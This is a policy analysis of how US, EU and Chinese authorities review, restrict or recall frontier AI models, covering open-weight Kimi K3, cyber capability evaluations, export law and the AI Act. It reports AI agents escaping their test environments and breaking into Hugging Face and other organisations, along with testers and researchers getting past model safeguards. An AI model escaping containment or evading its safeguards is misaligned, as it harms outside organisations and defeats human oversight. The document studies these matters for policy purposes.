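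The evidence also supports the complaint about standards. OpenAI had no published test to pass, and Lutnick's late demand for more signatures suggests that officials had not agreed on whose approval was needed. The foundation's claim that the administration had no standard at all is harder to show, because CAISI may have applied one in private.

Khan's further claim that the government had imposed "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" was wrong. Fable 5 returned two days after PYMNTS reported the claim. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 became public, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The government focused its pressure on the few models that officials compared to Mythos.

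OpenAI's compliance also doesn't prove that officials would have punished a refusal. Companies sometimes hold models back without being asked. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in early August it was holding back Astra after preliminary tests suggested the model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. GPT-5.6 was different because OpenAI had judged it ready for the public and said so.

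Altman told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The review of GPT-5.6 was quick. Outsiders can't judge whether it was fair without knowing what CAISI found or what OpenAI changed. Altman implied that the process was not yet easy to understand when he said he expected the next review to go better because OpenAI now knew how it worked. A developer going through its first review would not have that knowledge.

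## Open-weight models: Kimi K3 and the limits of restriction after publication

Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were closed models, so their developers could limit or withdraw access when officials wanted it. The Beijing company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). After that, it could no longer limit or withdraw access to the model in the same way.

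Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion at any moment. At about four bits per parameter, the files take up roughly 1.5 terabytes and fit on one consumer hard drive, but running the model requires data-centre servers.

The licence that Moonshot AI published with the weights lets anyone use, copy, alter and sell the model without paying a fee, and sets conditions only for large businesses. A company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year needs a separate agreement, and the biggest consumer products must display the name "Kimi K3".

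### What independent testers found

Moonshot's own benchmark table puts K3 close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most tasks. Some outside rankings supported this. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability.

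K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3 never did, though its score of 32% was higher than the 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model.

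K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, and it finished the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest US models reached step 28.5. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern using a copy of K3 that the firm ran itself. K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve any challenge in one suite of multi-stage attacks, but it solved nothing in the firm's hardest suite, which uses real targets.

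The two institutes had to turn off safeguards on the US models to measure their full abilities, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

They first published these findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Officials in both countries had notice and test results before the release, but they had no legal power over a company in Beijing. They might not have used such power anyway, since K3 was much less capable than the models that had alarmed them in the spring.

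### Why nobody can recall it

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. If Moonshot had decided on 28 July that K3 was too dangerous and tried to do the same, it could have shut down its own service and deleted the files from its Hugging Face page. But Willison (2026) had counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, and anyone who had downloaded the files could upload them elsewhere. The licence allows this and has no clause letting Moonshot withdraw permission.

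Private copies are even harder to restrict. Someone who runs K3 on their own or rented servers has no account for Moonshot to close and can leave out the company's filters, so the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people with the weights can often reverse such training easily. Even without reversing it, AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

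Moonshot can't repair published weights either. It can release a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

The same permanence makes open models attractive to honest users. AISI notes that they can run a model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it, because no provider can change or retire it. That reliability is likely to appeal to companies that lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June.

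### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to find an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and count the time between their releases. Results vary with the tests and what counts as catching up.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score on a general index to when the developer published the open model's weights. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind at release. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

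Epoch AI averaged the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. Epoch warns that such estimates may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones that developers can train for.

General scores are a poor guide to when a dangerous skill will spread, so the cyber estimates matter more here. AISI compared models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from cyber tests. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones.

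| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

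The best estimate of the lag in cyber skills is therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI measured for most of 2025. CAISI found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and that four-month gap is consistent with AISI's findings.

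If Lutnick's order of 12 June had stayed in force, foreigners shut out of Mythos 5 could still have downloaded a model with comparable skills on 4 November, less than five months later (last row of the table). The match is not complete, since the comparison rests on three simulations and neither model finished AISI's hardest one. Still, it suggests that restricting a closed model delays the spread of an ability by months, and the value of the restriction depends on what defenders do in that time.

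The gap could widen again. In July AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro did so within months, but that does not guarantee open models will match the next jump as quickly.

### What export law reaches

US export rules generally do not cover "published" software and technology, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting files on an open website counts as publication. K3 probably qualifies because its licence lets anyone redistribute the model, though it puts conditions on some large businesses. An "is informed" letter like Lutnick's can require a licence only for items the rules cover, so it would have little effect once the weights were public.

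The Biden administration accepted this limit in January 2025, when it issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting a weaker model would achieve little when a stronger one was freely available. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

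Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious one, because developers need large numbers of them to train a model like K3 and hosts need them to run it. The rules could also cover weights that a US developer has not yet published, or a private version of K3 that a US company has trained further. An order to stop a US developer from publishing at all would be legally less certain, partly because of free-speech law.

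### Where a state can still act

A government has the most control before publication, if the developer is within its jurisdiction. Washington could ask Amazon to delay publishing a model, and Beijing could ask Moonshot to do the same. Developers sometimes delay publication voluntarily, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August. During the two-week delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

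Z.ai used the interval to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told them these protections would be harder to enforce once the model was downloaded, and later tests support the critics. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed alternative.

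Evidence from Epoch AI is more independent. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do this by itself against six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords when the victim merely loaded a web page. So a two-week review can give partners a head start, but it does little to limit what people do with the model afterwards.

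After publication, a government can order a repository to remove the files. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey a lawful US order. Removal would make K3 harder for casual users to find, but Moonshot's model card also links to ModelScope, a Chinese repository that the US government does not control. People could also share the files directly.

Governments can control a model as large as K3 more effectively through hosting services, because few customers own servers that can run it. Several potential hosts are American. NVIDIA (2026) put K3 on its trial service on 20 August. A US ban on hosting would cut off many American businesses from K3 or push them to hosts abroad. It would hinder criminals less, because they could rent servers and load the model themselves.

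Cloud companies that rent out those servers could check who their customers are and watch for suspicious use. This is more plausible for K3 than for smaller models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, so it needs much less hardware. AISI estimated that one long run at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Jobs that small are hard to pick out from a cloud company's other business.

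### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments have restricted Chinese AI in practice, mostly after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025. Those measures concerned a different danger.

Italy's data protection authority acted first, barring the companies behind DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data on 30 January, after the companies told it that European law did not apply to them. Texas banned the app from state-issued devices the next day, over fears that China would harvest data. On 4 February Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices on security grounds. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app from mid-February until late April and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent.

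In each case the main worry was that information typed into the app would reach servers in China, where the state could demand it. The bans addressed that worry quickly, without requiring officials to test any model. Officials could name the company and its app, so the bans still applied when a new version came out.

None of them restricted the weights. Microsoft and Amazon were already offering DeepSeek's R1 model from their own data centres, so users' prompts did not have to go to China. A government that fears leaks can therefore avoid that risk by running a Chinese model on machines it controls. Its purchasing rules would still have to address whether the model gives biased answers or writes insecure code. A device ban also does not protect a hospital from an attacker who has downloaded the same weights.

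### Should US review leave out open models?

The voluntary US framework leaves out open models, most likely because of competition with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Trump had said a few days earlier that he did not want restrictions to leave the United States in second place. The administration also considered banning open models that summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

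Supporters of the exemption argue that defenders need models they can run themselves. Their best example is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but safeguards meant to keep the models from helping attackers blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used open models on its own machines.

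Z.ai makes a similar argument about fairness, saying that strong defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source maintainers as well as to the partners of a few closed-model companies. Researchers benefit too, because some safety work, including work by AISI's own staff, requires the weights.

The main argument against the exemption is that it removes review from releases that officials cannot reverse. Clark observes that most AI policy assumes a few companies whose services a government can influence, and that this assumption fails when models near the frontier have open weights. Amodei has made a similar objection.

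The two sides also disagree about speed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports his argument that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The Firefox experiment supports him, because the attacker succeeded before users received a fix that already existed. It also suggests that delivering fixes faster would help without restricting any models.

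Companies in this debate have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and it organised an alliance in July to promote open ones. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign that month's industry letter supporting open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it even though they also sell mostly closed models, so business interests don't explain every position.

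The existing framework gives officials no power to block a release, though much of the dispute treats review as if it meant prohibition. Extending the framework to open models, which are now exempt, would only let officials test the weights early and warn the makers of vulnerable software. This would delay the developer by up to a month. The exemption matters for American developers but changes little for Chinese models, because Moonshot has no need to take part and CAISI can test Moonshot's products anyway, as it did with K3.

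However, it matters only for some of their models. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest US open model, on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier, and K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been free to download for almost four weeks. Holding Ergo back would have hurt Amazon and its users while denying an attacker little, unless Ergo had an unusual skill that its general score didn't reflect. A review would be most useful for a model about to become the strongest open one in a dangerous field. Officials could find such models by comparing each new one with the best that anyone can already download, and let developers release the others without delay.

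## The European Union: a legal power to restrict or recall a model

In the American cases, officials relied on informal requests, a voluntary review and an export law written for other goods. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, deals with general-purpose models directly. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026 but has not yet used it.

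Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the duties behind this power since 2 August 2025, a year before the power itself took effect. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, spent that first year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these talks remain "a first tool of choice", and the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough.

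EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, just before the enforcement powers took effect. Holistic AI's *EU AI Act*, a reference edition, counts 36 changed articles and six new ones. The main change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring rather than models. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes in Articles 52, 91, 92, 93 or 101, which contain the notification duty, the enforcement powers and the fines.

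### Which models must be reported

The Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K3 does, would therefore cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

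Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. This notice can arrive well before release because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance. However, the notice only has to prove that the model meets the threshold, so officials learn from it that a large model is coming but not what the model can do.

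A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other criteria, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This matters for a model like GLM-5.3, which gained much of its skill at attacking software after pre-training. Article 52 doesn't define when a revision counts as a new model, though a revision of a model already on the list is less likely to go unnoticed.

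A designated developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider. If the Commission had designated GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, when it set the record on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI could not have asked until August. Three later models had broken the record by then. An outdated designation does limited harm, because it requires the developer to assess and reduce risks but doesn't take the model off the market. For the same reason, a fixed threshold that catches more models every year is less of a problem for the EU than for a government that restricts every model above its threshold.

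### From a question to a recall

The Commission has several powers to use against a model it is worried about, and the law sets few deadlines for using them.

| Power | What the Commission needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose | The Commission sets the company's deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Inadequate information, or a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission sets a deadline for access, but none applies to its own work |
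| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to comment |
| Urgent interim measure (2026 procedural rules) | Risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | No minimum |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days for the company to answer the preliminary findings |

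Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, the servers that host it and anything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. CAISI and Britain's AISI need the developer's consent for this kind of access.

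Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Act attaches no such condition to a recall, which is odd, since a recall is harsher. In practice the Commission would probably have to show something similar, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a court would ask why a milder one was not enough.

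Article 93 uses the word "request", but a company that doesn't comply can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or access.

The milder options make the Act better suited to selective restriction than export law was in June. The Commission could ask a developer to block one kind of request while the model stays on sale. It could also make a developer's own proposal binding. Anthropic made comparable promises to the US Commerce Department to get Fable 5 back on sale, but Article 93 already provides for such commitments and requires a formal decision.

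The power has two practical limits. First, it applies to the EU market. A recall would take the model from European users, including those who defend hospitals and banks, but an attacker elsewhere could keep using it unless the developer changed it worldwide. Second, a recall could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model.

### Urgent cases

The July rules also allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, it must find the matter urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. It must also find a *prima facie* breach, meaning one that appears to exist on a first look at the evidence.

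On paper, this would let the Commission act almost as fast as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did against Fable 5. But the Commission would have to accuse the developer of breaking a rule, which Lutnick did not have to do with Anthropic. A developer could assess its model carefully, adopt reasonable safeguards and still learn after release that someone had found a way around them. The model would then be dangerous, but the developer might not have broken a rule, in which case the Commission would have to use the slower route under Article 93.

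A company might also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission based the July rules on two articles of the Act that let it set out procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions blocking a model. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the new rule only lets it do so quickly. No court has had to decide, because the Commission has not yet used the interim power.

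### The company's rights

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see most of the rest of the file under confidentiality terms. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* notes that, for other measures, the Act borrows from an EU law on product safety checks. Under that law, authorities must give exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least 10 working days for comments, though they can skip the comment period in an emergency. Anthropic's side says the company had 90 minutes and no details of the threat on 12 June. A similar European decision would at least include reasons that the company could contest.

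These rights slow the process. Suppose the Commission gave a developer a month to answer questions, spent another month on an evaluation and then allowed two weeks for comments. A restriction would take about ten weeks, even if officials needed no time to read the responses or reach a decision. Many customers would have moved to newer models by then. The power is therefore more useful against a developer's continuing practices, or an ability that passes from one version to the next, than against a single release.

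### Forty people

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising findings by *The New York Times*, reports that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. This figure is the best available guide to the size of the office's technical staff. It would be reasonable for examining a few models in depth, but it is small relative to the pace of releases.

The Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate models, and it appointed its scientific panel in June. But the experts must have no recent ties to the developer, and many of the best-qualified people in this small field have worked for an AI developer. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

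In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models' weights, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

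### Agents that left their test environments

The first serious test of the Act concerns incidents at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models broke out of environments meant to keep them off the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

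Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

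On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Officials had not asked for a restriction or imposed a fine over these incidents. The separate EU action over xAI's Grok is based on other law.

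Nearly five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and in that time OpenAI had replaced its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The delay is easier to defend than it would be for a dangerous model on sale, because the Commission is asking how two companies contain their models, and the answer will still matter for the next generation. But three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament want the Commission to go further, and in an open letter in November they asked EU leaders to support every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

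### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, thinks the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers disagree, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research.

Article 2(6) of the Act, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, the Act does not yet regulate a model under test, so the model's escape can't breach the Act.

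The Commission probably could not avoid the exemption for testing before release by arguing that this was real-world testing. Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the agents certainly acted on real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face.

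The better reply is that the Act gives developers some duties before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) explains that developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them before first placing them on the market, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Article 52 also requires notice of a model still in training. It would be strange for the Act to require a dangerous test but not regulate whether the company carried it out safely.

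OpenAI and Anthropic also sell other advanced models in Europe, and must assess and reduce their risks. If the same staff and security practices protect both the tested models and the ones on sale, an escape is evidence about the security of both. The Commission's questions about changes in risk assessment and security fit this reasoning. Under it, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the escaped model was itself subject to the Act.

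If the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for models "before they are placed on the market" is hard to apply. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident began with tests of an unreleased model, so it probably has a good argument that the exemption covers that model. The Commission's case would be strongest if it could point to a specific weakness that carried over to a released product.

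### Models that never leave the company

Even if the Commission won, the Act would still have a gap, because it is mainly a law about products. A developer could finish testing a model, decide not to sell it, and use it for years to write code or design its successors. The developer would then no longer be preparing the model for release, so the duty to test before release might never apply.

The AI Act's drafters saw part of this problem. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exception excludes models with systemic risk, so a developer could not rely on it to run such a model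 inside a European office.

The leading American developers can do most of this work in the United States, though. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, including the developer's own use there. A model that runs only on American servers for American staff arguably would not meet that definition, even if it broke into a European company's network. Other laws might make the attack a crime, but they would apply after the damage was done.

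The remedies also fit internal use poorly. A developer can't withdraw or recall a model it has never supplied to anyone, and a ban on selling it would change nothing. The Commission would need to use its power to require risk reduction, such as better containment, and the developer could reply that the Act didn't cover the model.

The US framework has a similar gap because it is designed for models that developers plan to share with trusted partners. To cover internal use, a law would have to impose duties on developers who train or run models within the regulator's jurisdiction, and for the largest American developers that regulator would have to be American.

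## China: registration of AI services before public launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China normally has to put it through a government review first. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires such approval. China had cleared 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, so it offers the best evidence on whether a state can review AI products individually while letting the industry move quickly. But Chinese reviewers mainly check the content a service produces, whereas US officials in 2026 were worried about what a model could do to computer networks.

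### Who has to file

The system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other central agencies on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

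A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This test depends on the service's influence over the public, not on the computing power or capability of the model behind it. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that regulators had already used the test in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick videos for a feed.

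A company that runs its own model needs a full filing (*bei'an*), which the CAC reviews nationally. If a company's product calls a model that has already passed this review, the company only needs a registration (*dengji*) with the local office and does not have to submit a security assessment report. Reviewers can therefore examine a model once and let hundreds of applications use it.

### How a service passes

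Guangzhou's industry bureau describes the procedure in a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The company assesses its own service and sends the provincial internet office a report, along with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with the content filters on and one with them off.

Provincial officials read the documents and test the service. If it fails, the company corrects the paperwork or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the CAC does a second review and its own technical evaluation, then issues a filing number. A company that fails at the national stage has to file again.

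The two accounts let officials compare the model's own output with what an ordinary user would see. CAISI gets similar access only when developers agree.

The numerical test comes from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted the standard.

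| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a model could pass despite giving 100 bad answers out of 1,000, answering 15 questions it should have refused and refusing 15 it should have answered. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter, which makes it stricter than it looks. Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly, and must refresh the question banks monthly.

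The standard also covers training data. A company must reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. When assessors check at least 4,000 items of the training data by hand, at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content.

The limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea that other governments could copy. Anthropic published no such figure for Fable 5's new classifier.

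The limit also means that a general chatbot that refused to discuss politics would risk failing, because the questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". General chatbots therefore have to answer such questions in a way that satisfies the content test.

### What the reviewers look for

The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups. The first covers eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The third covers five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and the fourth covers seven violations of personal rights, such as defamation. The last two risks are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such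 as medicine.

A question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others. That makes at least 400 questions on core values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on the other risks. The company can choose how to distribute the remaining 870 of the required 2,000.

The 31 risks don't explicitly include cyberattacks or biological weapons. A reviewer could fit them under national security, physical harm to others or "other content prohibited by laws", and a cautious company could write questions about them, but the standard doesn't require this. Its provisions on backdoors and injection attacks protect the model from attackers but don't measure the model's ability to carry out attacks.

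A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could therefore pass without anyone measuring that skill. The test also uses questions and answers rather than long tasks such as the British institute's simulated network attack. A 90% pass mark makes little sense for the worst dangers, because even one usable recipe for a pathogen would be unacceptable.

### How many services, and how fast

The CAC (国家网信办) publishes new totals every two months. The table's latest figures come from its most recent notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

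| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month and more than the 446 it cleared in all of 2025. The pace rose during the year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings in January and February and 133 in September and October.

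Filing in Beijing took two months on average by February, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city has since set up four "service stations" that check applications before companies submit them, and officials say this has greatly shortened the process. The CAC's totals count only services that passed, so outsiders can't tell how many companies failed or gave up.

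Local governments have reasons to want high numbers of filings and registrations. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, by 崔, 范 and colleagues, lists dozens of local schemes that reward companies for passing the review. One Beijing development zone pays 1 million yuan for a newly filed model, and Shanghai's Xuhui district pays a company up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations.

Beijing also plans to let its service stations register products themselves, initially as a pilot. 千龙网's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026) reports that the city will spot-check their work and judge each station every year on the number of products it registers and their quality. The spot checks and quality measure should discourage lax approvals, but a station that rejects products will still have a lower count.

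### What happens when the model changes

Two months would be far too long if every revision needed a new review, because Chinese developers update their models so often.

The Guangzhou guide notes that the law requires providers to file changes. But the notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) records one changed filing in September and October, when the list already held more than 1,100 services. DeepSeek switched from V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash in the same period. Some of the 133 new filings may be new versions under new names, but the notice doesn't list those separately.

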